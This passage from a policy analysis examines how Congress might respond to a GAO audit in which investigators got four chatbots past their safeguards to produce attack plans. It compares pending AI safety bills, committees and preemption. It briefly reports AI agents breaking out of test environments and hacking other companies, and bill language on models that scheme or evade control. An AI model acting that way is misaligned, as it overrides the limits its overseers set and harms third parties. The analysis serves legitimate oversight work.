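Hickok and Rotenberg, of the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, think Schumer's mistake was doing so much of this work in private. They objected to the off-the-record meetings in a June 2023 letter to him. But secrecy was probably not the main reason no law passed. Senate committees also held public hearings on AI that year, including Hassan's in September, and the bill she later introduced with Romney expired within weeks.

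There is still a good case for holding the discussion in public, because voters and outside experts can't judge a company's explanation if they never hear it. Hassan will have some reason to close part of her hearing, to keep the GAO's prompts secret. But that reason doesn't apply to most of what the companies could tell senators about when they call the police or how often their safeguards fail.

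### Objections to a new committee

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that moving AI out of the standing committees "makes no sense", according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Some Democrats who expect to become chairs also fear that a new committee would disrupt work under way. Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, wants supporters of the new committee to specify what it would cover.

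Cruz and the incoming chairs have an obvious interest in keeping the subject, since a new committee could reduce their influence. But moving it could also disrupt existing work. Cruz had been preparing an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. In September, people who spoke to Gold (2026) for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* considered it the only such bill with a chance before 2027. Members and staff of a new committee would have to learn the details of a bill like that, and might reopen compromises that had taken months to reach.

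Wyden's objection is harder to answer. Gallego's list includes subjects that belong to many Senate committees, and a select committee that tried to cover them all could spend its time on introductory hearings. A committee limited to dangerous uses of the most advanced models could build expertise on problems like those the GAO found, but its supporters would have to leave jobs, energy and children's safety to other committees.

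### What a new committee could and could not do

Some select committees can send bills to the Senate floor. The Select Committee on Intelligence, for example, drafts the annual bill that authorises spending on the intelligence agencies. The Special Committee on Aging holds hearings and publishes reports but cannot send bills to the floor. Senators would have to specify in the resolution creating an AI committee whether it could do so.

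From 1946 to 1977, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could send bills on nuclear technology to both chambers, a power the Joint Economic Committee lacks. The atomic energy committee is a useful precedent for Van Hollen's plan because Congress created it to deal with a new and dangerous technology.

A committee that can't send bills to the floor can still influence legislation. Its members can introduce its recommendations as an ordinary bill, and the majority leader can use Senate procedures to put a bill on the calendar without a committee's approval. But if Schumer did this often, he would antagonise the chairs whose cooperation he needs on other legislation. He would more likely ask them to take up the recommendations, as he did in 2024. Such a select committee would have more staff and formal authority than his four-senator group had, but it would still depend on other committees to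 act.

Each existing committee can send bills to the floor, but only on part of AI policy. Commerce would probably get a bill on safety testing, and Hassan's committee would probably get one on reporting dangerous users. Changes to criminal law would normally go to the Judiciary Committee.

Bills from separate committees might conflict. One could require a company to keep records of suspicious conversations while another, meant to protect privacy, required it to delete them. Someone would have to notice the conflict and persuade the two chairs to resolve it. A select committee could do that, but so could Schumer's office, or the chairs could agree to coordinate with each other.

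Creating a new committee would also take time. Republicans could block a resolution to create a select committee unless at least four of them voted to end debate. A joint committee would also need the agreement of the House, though Democrats will control that chamber. Party leaders would then choose the members, who would need to hire staff. Even if the Senate acted quickly, a new committee would probably not be ready for a serious investigation before spring.

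A select committee therefore seems better suited to building expertise over several years than to responding to the GAO report. The existing committees could start in January and work together without any new institution. On 4 December, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, asked the chairs of Commerce and Banking to hold a joint hearing on 17 December with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing*, 2026). Hassan could propose a similar hearing on the GAO's findings with Commerce or Judiciary, so that senators from both committees would hear the same evidence before they drafted bills.

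### Inquiries by other committees

Several other committees are already investigating the AI industry or have members who want them to. The latest promises collected by Hendrix and Jackson concern Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Lawmakers want to know whether Nvidia complied with export controls on advanced chips, and what part the Trump administration played in the company's November decision to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive.

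Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said Huang and Nvidia's board owed Congress answers about the export controls. Andy Kim wants Huang, Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to testify under oath before that committee. The committee had scheduled a hearing for 3 December, but Lutnick was no longer on its witness list. In the House, the intelligence and foreign affairs committees and the select committee on China arranged to interview Huang on 1 December. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat due to become Speaker, has promised a "wide-ranging investigation" in the new Congress.

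The Nvidia inquiries overlap little with Hassan's hearing. Export controls don't address why ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok helped the GAO's investigators, though they may slow the development of the Chinese open-weight models that attackers could turn to. The inquiries are more likely to compete with hers for senators' time and public attention. Kim, for instance, was the senior Democrat at the Homeland Security subcommittee's hearing on AI agents.

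Other senators have taken up questions closer to Hassan's, but so far only in letters to the administration. Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, urged the White House to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and AI-assisted hacking, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They wrote to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also leads a White House task force on superintelligence. Hassan's committee has a strong claim to part of this subject because it oversees the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency.

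In August, Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee on Intelligence, joined four other Democrats in asking how the administration decides whether a new model threatens national security. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office, describes their concern that the standards are opaque. Hassan could ask officials whether those standards cover ordinary bombs and attacks on the grid, or only more exotic threats, but Warner's committee is better placed to examine any classified answer.

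If Hassan asks what happens when an AI company warns the FBI about a user, her questions will also concern the judiciary committees. The House Judiciary Committee oversees both the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, according to *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), a one-page guide from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, that helps congressional staff find the right committee. A joint inquiry could trace a warning from the company to the FBI and then to the local police. If the committees worked separately, each agency could tell its own overseers that the delay happened elsewhere.

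## Which bills are on the table, and would they address what the GAO found?

Hassan promised on 18 November to push for AI safety legislation in the new Congress. As of 5 December 2026, it is unclear whether she or anyone else has introduced a bill that cites the GAO report. Most AI bills now before Congress are older than the report, so they cannot be responses to it.

Members of the House announced two proposals on 19 November, the day after the GAO released the report, but the timing was probably a coincidence. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a summary of changes to a bill that dates from July. Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of a new bill, which they could hardly have written in a day. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026),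 the announcement from Jacobs's office, does not mention the GAO report. In it, Jacobs complains about models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

She was describing incidents like the July break-in at Hugging Face, which prompted much of this year's AI legislation. In that break-in, AI agents did things nobody had asked them to do. The GAO's tests showed a different problem, because the chatbots did what a user asked when they should have refused. A bill written to stop agents from acting without instructions may do little to fix that.

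The table shows how each proposal would apply to the GAO's bomb scenario, in which a chatbot helps someone plan an attack with conventional explosives. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January will expire, but its sponsors can reintroduce it.

| Proposal | Latest known status | Does it cover help with a conventional bombing? | Would anyone have to find or report the failure? | Who could order a repair? |
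|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | In House committees; sponsor summarised an update on 19 November | No | No | Commerce secretary, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline published 19 November | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; some official could stop a dangerous model |
| Lieu–Moran "kill switch" bill | Introduced in the House | Unclear | Unclear | Homeland Security could apparently order a shutdown |
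| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | In the Senate Commerce Committee | Possibly | Energy Department might find it | Mainly left to a later law |
| Hawley–Murphy liability bill | Introduced by 1 October | No, only hacking | No | Nobody, for this scenario |
| Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill | Under negotiation in September | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act | Passed the House in November 2025 | Yes, if a terrorist organisation is involved | Homeland Security would report on threats, not on safeguards | Nobody |

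### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act in July with Trahan and four other members, two from each party. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The sponsors took seven weeks to turn part of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, into the bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called that fast for Congress on any subject.

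Progress on the bill then slowed. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the sponsors, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September, and hoped to add rules on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But Speaker Mike Johnson signalled in mid-September that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the election (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

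Trahan's November summary covers guaranteed access for evaluators, corrective orders, civil penalties, incident reporting and a Commerce Department office. The full text had not yet been published, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service. The release attributes the update to her, and it is unclear whether Obernolte supports the changes. For now, the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows in the most detail how such a law would work.

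The bill would apply to frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) computing operations. Larger developers would have more duties. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework that sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It would also have to follow the framework and pay for a yearly outside audit of its compliance.

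Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an independent verification organisation. This verifier would judge whether the company's promises were good enough, in addition to an auditor's check on whether the company had kept them. The verifier would need a licence from a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. It would have access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months to the company and the under secretary at the same time. All four companies in the GAO's tests are probably large enough to need a verifier.

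These duties mostly concern catastrophic risk, which has a narrow meaning in the bill. A model must contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

- give help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
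- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A car or truck bomb could easily do enough harm. The one that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 killed 168 people. But the weapons in the bill do not include conventional explosives. Explosives contain chemicals, but in law a chemical weapon normally means a poison. The chatbots did not act without human oversight either, since the GAO's investigators told them what to do. It would be a stretch to argue that the chatbots evaded their developers' control by breaking the developers' rules, because the investigators got around the safeguards.

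The platforms' plans for attacking the electrical grid also fall outside the definition, because they involve a drone and firearms, not hacking. The attacks might also cause too little damage to qualify. Gunmen who fired on a substation near San Jose, California, in 2013 did about $15 million in damage. A long blackout could cost businesses far more, but lost sales may not count as damage to property.

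Even for the weapons it covers, the bill excludes information that people can find "in a substantially similar form" outside an AI model. The GAO conceded that the platforms had only combined known facts. If the bill covered car bombs, a court might therefore have to decide whether a finished plan is "substantially similar" to the dozens of web pages behind it.

The bill would not have required the companies to report the GAO's results. A developer would have to tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and tell the police within 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), loss of control over the model, some kinds of deception by it, and actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The GAO's tests harmed nobody, and even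 if a bomber killed 100 people using a chatbot's plan, the company would not have to report it under this rule, because the bill does not count a conventional bombing as a catastrophic risk.

The reporting rule does not cover dangerous users either. When OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025, it chose not to tell the police, and it could make the same choice under this bill.

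A verifier might still come across the weakness that the GAO found. Verifiers would probably want to know how well a platform blocks questions about biological weapons, and a trick that gets past those safeguards may also work for questions about bombs. The GAO's investigators used common techniques that any competent verifier would try. But the company could then fix only its safeguards against biological weapons, and the bill would give the verifier no basis for demanding more.

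For risks the bill does cover, a verifier could recommend repairs. The US attorney general and state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports could seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The commerce secretary could restrict or suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The corrective orders in Trahan's update might let the government require a repair without a shutdown. These orders would help with the GAO's findings only if they cover a wider range of risks than the July bill does.

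Under the July bill, the GAO would report to Congress every year on the verifiers and their independence from the AI industry, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The GAO would not do the testing itself.

Verification would also start slowly. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence is issued to hire a verifier. If the bill became law in April 2027 and the first such licence were issued at the end of that year, these developers might not need a verifier until the end of 2028.

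Much of the criticism has concerned the state laws that the bill would displace. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, judged the earlier discussion draft harmful on balance for that reason in *Congress Should Do Something*. After the sponsors narrowed the preemption provision, Bullock called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but noted that it still had some flaws, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases.

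Another objection is that companies would keep too much control over their own oversight. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would partly meet these requests. The under secretary would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but each developer would set the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, and would choose and pay its own verifier. Similarly, before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that sold risky mortgage securities paid credit-rating agencies to rate those securities.

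Under the bill, the under secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This is a real deterrent to leniency, but the government would first have to discover the failure, for example through covert tests like the GAO's.

Supporters can also defend the narrow definition of risk. A biological weapon could kill far more people than a car bomb, and it makes sense for the few people qualified to evaluate advanced models to spend most of their time on the worst dangers. But the GAO's investigators needed less than 12 hours to get a plan from each platform, so adding conventional attacks to a six-month review would probably not take much time away from other work.

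### The SAFE AI Act and emergency powers

Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer call their proposal the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It would require developers of frontier models to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work, with civil penalties for violations. Maloy said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. States could set stricter rules than the federal ones. Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text and coordinating with the committees responsible for the subject.

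Jacobs spoke of threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security. A car bomb or an attack on a substation would fit that description, but bills often define threats more narrowly than press releases do. The sponsors have asked for comments and now have the GAO's findings, so they could still decide to include conventional attacks.

They also have to decide what counts as an incident. If the word covers only harm that has already happened, a company that discovers a user has obtained a workable bomb plan may not have to report it. In the United States, pilots can report near misses to a confidential system run by NASA, so that airlines and regulators can learn from a mistake before it kills anyone. An equivalent rule for chatbots could cover serious safeguard failures even if no attack followed. It would need a high threshold, because a service with hundreds of millions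 of users probably gives some harmful answers every day.

The proposal's most drastic power is what Jacobs called "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Two other House members, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have a similar bill that would require AI companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person can activate, Solender reported. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes what is apparently the same bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm". Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in.

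Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that a law can easily authorise a shutdown without making clear what evidence would justify one. An official could then act too soon, on a rumour or for political reasons, or wait too long for fear of being wrong.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would limit that discretion. The commerce secretary would have to explain an order in writing and state what the company must do to have it lifted. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These limits would make abuse less likely, but someone would still have to judge whether a catastrophe was imminent. A company that ignored an order could face penalties of up to $10 million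 a day for each violation.

An official with this power would find it hard to use in response to the GAO's findings. All four platforms had the weakness in the spring, and people went on using them through the summer and autumn. If the government suspended one platform, an attacker could switch to another, and if it suspended all four, hundreds of millions of people would lose a service that nearly all of them use lawfully. A shutdown order also could not stop people from using open-weight models they had already downloaded. An order to fix the weakness by a set date, followed by another test, seems more suitable.

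### Testing by the government

The main Senate bill on testing comes from Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who worked with Hassan on the scam letters, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Both sit on the Homeland Security Committee, but the Senate referred their bill to the Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). In September 2026 they wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", Solender reported. It is unclear whether the bill has advanced since.

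The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a program for testing the most advanced systems. Developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days, Congress would receive a plan for permanent oversight, which could include standards, certification and licensing.

The plan would have to cover models' "weaponization potential", their ability to copy themselves and their tendency to scheme, according to the text on Congress.wiki. A chatbot that designs a car bomb arguably has weaponization potential, but the sponsors may have had more exotic weapons in mind, and much of the bill concerns longer-term risks. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a supportive analysis from a research institute that warns of human extinction, notes that the bill mentions nationalisation as a way to prevent or manage superintelligence, meaning AI far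 more capable than people.

The Energy Department would be a good choice to repeat the GAO's tests. Its national laboratories have experts on both explosives and the electrical grid, and they do not depend on AI companies for income. They would have to test the platforms as the GAO did, using them as the public does, with all the filters and account rules around the model. A laboratory that tested only the model might miss a filter that would have blocked a dangerous answer, or a weakness in how the service handles a long conversation.

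If the department found a weakness, the bill offers no obvious way to fix it quickly. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress the "empirical data, lessons, and insights" it needs for oversight, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in its database of AI laws and bills. Congress would probably have to pass another law to impose any standards the department recommended.

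That delay is the bill's main weakness as a response to the GAO. Congress already knows that patient users can get past the safeguards on four leading platforms, and a year of testing would postpone any remedy. But it does not know how often such attempts succeed, whether some platforms block them much better than others, or which safeguards work. Rules written without that knowledge could require expensive measures that don't work. Congress could instead set a few basic requirements now and have the Energy Department gather evidence for stricter ones.

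### Liability after an attack

Hawley's other bill, introduced with Chris Murphy of Connecticut after the Hugging Face break-in, would make AI developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, Graham reported on 1 October. The bill would not depend on tests. It is unclear whether a committee has considered it.

The bill would not apply to any of the GAO's four plans, because bombings and shootings are not hacking incidents. It would have been more relevant if the investigators had asked the platforms to break into a utility's computers. To cover the GAO's plans, the sponsors would have to make companies liable for other crimes that their products help people commit. That is a bigger step, because the user, not the company, deliberately chooses to plan a bombing.

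Defenders of liability argue that the prospect of paying damages changes what companies do before anyone is harmed. This is their reply to the usual complaint that liability comes too late for the victims. Suppose a company faces a 1 percent chance each year of a $1 billion judgment. Its expected loss is $10 million a year, so a safeguard that removed the risk for $5 million would pay for itself. The government would not have to know which safeguard works best, because the company would have a reason to find out.

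Liability works less well for the worst attacks, because the damages could exceed what a company can pay, and it has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond that point. Victims would also have to show that the chatbot's help mattered. In the Florida State shooting, for instance, OpenAI could argue that Ikner would have found the same facts elsewhere. And if a company's own records could help a victim win in court, the company would have an incentive not to look too closely for dangerous users. A liability law would therefore work better alongside a duty to keep records and report serious failures.

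### The bill under negotiation in the Senate

Gold reported that Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were working on a bill that could appear as early as mid-September. According to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Klobuchar promised "commonsense guardrails to address the risks posed by AI systems". It is unclear whether the senators have since introduced the bill, and Klobuchar's phrase is too general to show whether it would cover a conventional bombing.

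The bill's origins suggest that it might not address what the GAO found. LaCasse wrote that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was a large part of the motivation, and Coxon had warned about a race to build AI that improves itself, which is a different problem from people planning attacks with today's chatbots. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, was reportedly planning a bill that would ban companies from developing superintelligence. That bill also addresses a different problem, because a company could obey the ban and still sell a chatbot that helps someone plan a bombing.

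The Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune effort has no public text, so the main objection to it is that the senators are negotiating in private. If a definition leaves out the GAO's scenarios, outsiders can't point that out until the sponsors have already made their compromises. The senators could fairly answer that a bipartisan bill is more likely to pass and that a committee can amend it in public later. Hassan's hearing could help by putting the GAO's findings on the record before then.

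### A yearly assessment of terrorists' use of AI

August Pfluger's Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act is the only one of these bills known to have passed either chamber. According to Pfluger's office, the House passed it in November 2025, a month before the GAO began its audit. It still needs the Senate's approval.

The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to produce a yearly assessment of the threat to the United States from terrorist organisations that use generative AI. Of the bills, it comes closest to the GAO's subject, since terrorists often use ordinary explosives and firearms. But the people who used ChatGPT before the attacks in Las Vegas, Florida and British Columbia were not known to work for terrorist organisations. An assessment limited to organised groups could miss the lone attackers whom a chatbot might help most.

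The bill would place no duty on AI companies. If the department learned that a chatbot had helped a terrorist group plan a bombing, it could describe the case in its assessment, but the bill would not let it order the company to do anything.

The GAO's audit could not show how often real attackers use the platforms or whether the risk is growing. An assessment that counted cases the same way every year could begin to answer both questions, though it would have to account for the overall growth in chatbot use. Pfluger has asked the GAO to study much the same subject, so the department could build on the GAO's work.

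### What a bill based on the GAO's findings would need

To cover the GAO's scenarios, Congress would have to do more than add "explosive" to the FRONTIER Act's list of weapons. The help would still have to be "not publicly available", and the GAO accepted that the information was not new. A bill would also have to cover help that saves an attacker a great deal of work by finding, combining and correcting public information. For attacks on the grid, it would have to count the harm from a blackout as well as the damage to equipment.

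Hassan's 2024 bill also leaves out conventional weapons, so she would have to widen its scope to revive it as a response to the audit. Her research bill with Jim Banks is more relevant to the cause of the failures, but it would not require anyone to fix them.

Under a wider definition, a company that fears a penalty may refuse more legitimate questions about explosives or the grid. A bill could reduce this problem by penalising companies only for weak safeguards against detailed plans to attack real places. All four of the GAO's plans named specific places, so such a rule could have covered them.

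Congress could have a regulator set a limit on how often safeguards fail, since no law can sensibly require that they never do. For example, testers posing as ordinary users could make 20 independent attempts on a platform, each lasting up to 12 hours, and the platform would pass if no more than two produced a workable plan. A platform whose safeguards failed in half of all such attempts would pass only about once in 5,000 tests, while one with a 5 percent failure rate would pass about 92 percent of the time. The prompting would take at most 240 hours, or six working weeks for one person, though experts would still have to check the plans.

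The July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow covert tests like these, because applicants for a verifier's licence would propose their own methods, but it would not require them. A verifier who works openly with a company's staff may not see what an anonymous user sees. Congress could instead assign the testing to the GAO or the Energy Department, which do not depend on developers for business.

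If a platform failed a test, a regulator would need the power to set a deadline for repairs and order a retest. The company would also need some protection for its methods, because publishing the prompts that worked would help attackers. The FRONTIER Act would let developers remove such details from published reports if they send the under secretary an unredacted copy.

A duty to warn the authorities about dangerous users could go in a separate bill, which the Senate might send to Hassan's committee. The bill would have to specify how specific a threat must be before a company reports it, how quickly the company must act and what the Department of Homeland Security should do next. None of the proposals with a published text or summary clearly does this. Such a bill could have made a difference in Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's staff had reviewed the attacker's account months before the attack.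 It wouldn't help with users the company never notices, so better safeguards would still be necessary.

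## What stands between these bills and law?

Any AI safety bill in the new Congress will probably need some Republican votes in the Senate, and President Donald Trump could then veto it. Before the midterms, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Giella suggested that Trump might have to reconsider on AI, one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

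### The votes

Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate and then a simple majority to pass. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Democrats and the independents who sit with them will have 56 Senate seats. As of 5 December, with a few House races still undecided, Democrats had won 260 to 262 of the 435 House seats.

| Step | Votes required | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
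|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260–262 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260–262 | 28–30 |

These figures assume that every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill. If six Democratic senators voted against it, supporters would need 10 Republican senators to end debate and 17 to override a veto.

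Congress overrode only one of Trump's ten first-term vetoes, his veto of the annual defense bill. Sponsors of AI bills could try to attach them to the next defense bill, which a president would find harder to veto than a bill on AI alone. The Senate can pass some budget bills without 60 votes, but its rules limit that procedure to matters such as spending and taxes, so a requirement to test chatbots would probably not qualify.

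### What the administration wants

In September, Trump acknowledged a need for some AI regulation but gave no specifics, and he blamed unidentified "negative forces" for warnings that AI was moving too fast, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He also said that month that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", CBS News reported in *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

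Trump has been much more specific about state laws. In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would override conflicting state laws. He argued that 50 sets of rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups, that some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate beyond their own borders.

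The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" state AI laws and withhold some broadband money from states that have them. Trump's advisers were to draft a proposal for Congress that would not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most aspects of data centers or state governments' own use of AI, and they could add other exceptions. These exceptions apply only to the proposal, so they do not prevent the task force from suing over a state child safety law, for example.

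The White House released the proposal, its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2026. It asks Congress not to create any new federal body to write AI rules and to rely instead on existing regulators and industry-led standards. The under secretary in the FRONTIER Act, who would license the companies that check AI developers, looks a lot like what the White House opposes. The sponsors could reply that the under secretary would work within the existing Commerce Department.

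The White House also wrote that states should not be able to penalise AI developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", a request that bears directly on the GAO's scenarios. Under such a rule, a state could not punish a developer if someone used its chatbot to plan a bombing. But the White House also wants states to keep enforcing general laws against AI developers. Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI relies on general criminal law and concerns a crime that a user allegedly committed, so it is unclear which principle would take precedence.

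In June 2026, Trump set up a voluntary review of new AI models through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which are advanced enough to qualify. Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

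The order says that nothing in its section on new models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. It also does not direct officials to check whether a model will help someone plan a bombing, so a chatbot could pass the review and still fail a test like the GAO's.

Ten days after signing it, the administration showed it could stop a model anyway. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an undisclosed security concern that was later described as a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department fully lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to the August letter from five Democratic senators that Senator Warner's office published.

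The GAO found jailbreaks on four platforms that spring, but the government did not suspend all four. The senators asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak or a fixable weakness from an unacceptable danger, and whether independent experts could help design the tests. They wanted Congress to write the standards into law. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, who led the letter, said in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) that companies need "clear rules, not constantly changing dictates". That argument might appeal to a company that would otherwise oppose regulation, because a predictable test may cost it less than a sudden shutdown.

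On 29 September, Trump announced that he and a group of AI company leaders had signed an accord that includes internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An accord can bring in outside reviewers faster than Congress can, but Trump presented this one as self-policing, and a company that breaks a voluntary promise does not face the fines in the FRONTIER Act.

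The White House does not appear to have responded publicly to the GAO report. Outages in November at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN added to worries about AI, but the administration insisted that the incidents were not linked, Giella reported. It is unclear which of the pending safety bills, if any, Trump would sign.

### Should states be able to go further?

The argument over preemption, when federal law overrides state law, is partly about who should make the rules. A developer usually offers the same model nationwide, so one large state with strict rules can in effect set them for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. Supporters of a single national rule also say that national security is a federal responsibility and that small companies cannot afford lawyers in 50 states.

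Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has repeatedly failed to pass a broad AI law, while states have acted. California, for example, passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. States can also try different rules and learn from one another. The cost to start-ups is a weaker objection when safety laws apply only to the largest developers, as many of the FRONTIER Act's duties would.

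Preemption can do the most harm where a federal law is narrow. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does not treat a conventional bombing as a catastrophic risk. If Congress passed that definition and also barred states from regulating how developers guard against misuse, no government could require a fix for what the GAO found. If the federal law only set minimum standards, a state could add its own rules on explosives. A narrow preemption clause might also allow this.

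People who want the same safety duties can disagree about these bills because of how the bills treat state law. The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would impose similar duties, but the first would displace some state laws and the second would let states be stricter. Someone who expects states to do little may accept preemption to get a federal law, while someone who values California's law, or expects better state laws, could lose more from preemption than they gain.

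Congress has twice declined to preempt state AI laws when the proposal offered little to replace them. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's main tax and spending bill, and Congress later kept a similar ban out of the defense bill, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). Opposition to the ban was weaker than the Senate vote suggests, since Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

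The administration has had more success in court. On 9 April 2026, xAI, the company behind Grok, sued to block Colorado's AI law, which targets discrimination by algorithms. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A court blocked the law three days later, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). Colorado lawmakers then advanced a narrower replacement.

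The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption effort since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Its claim about the president is well supported, since an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Its claim about agencies is more debatable. A federal regulation can override state law if Congress has given the agency the necessary power, and there is disagreement over whether any agency has that power for AI.

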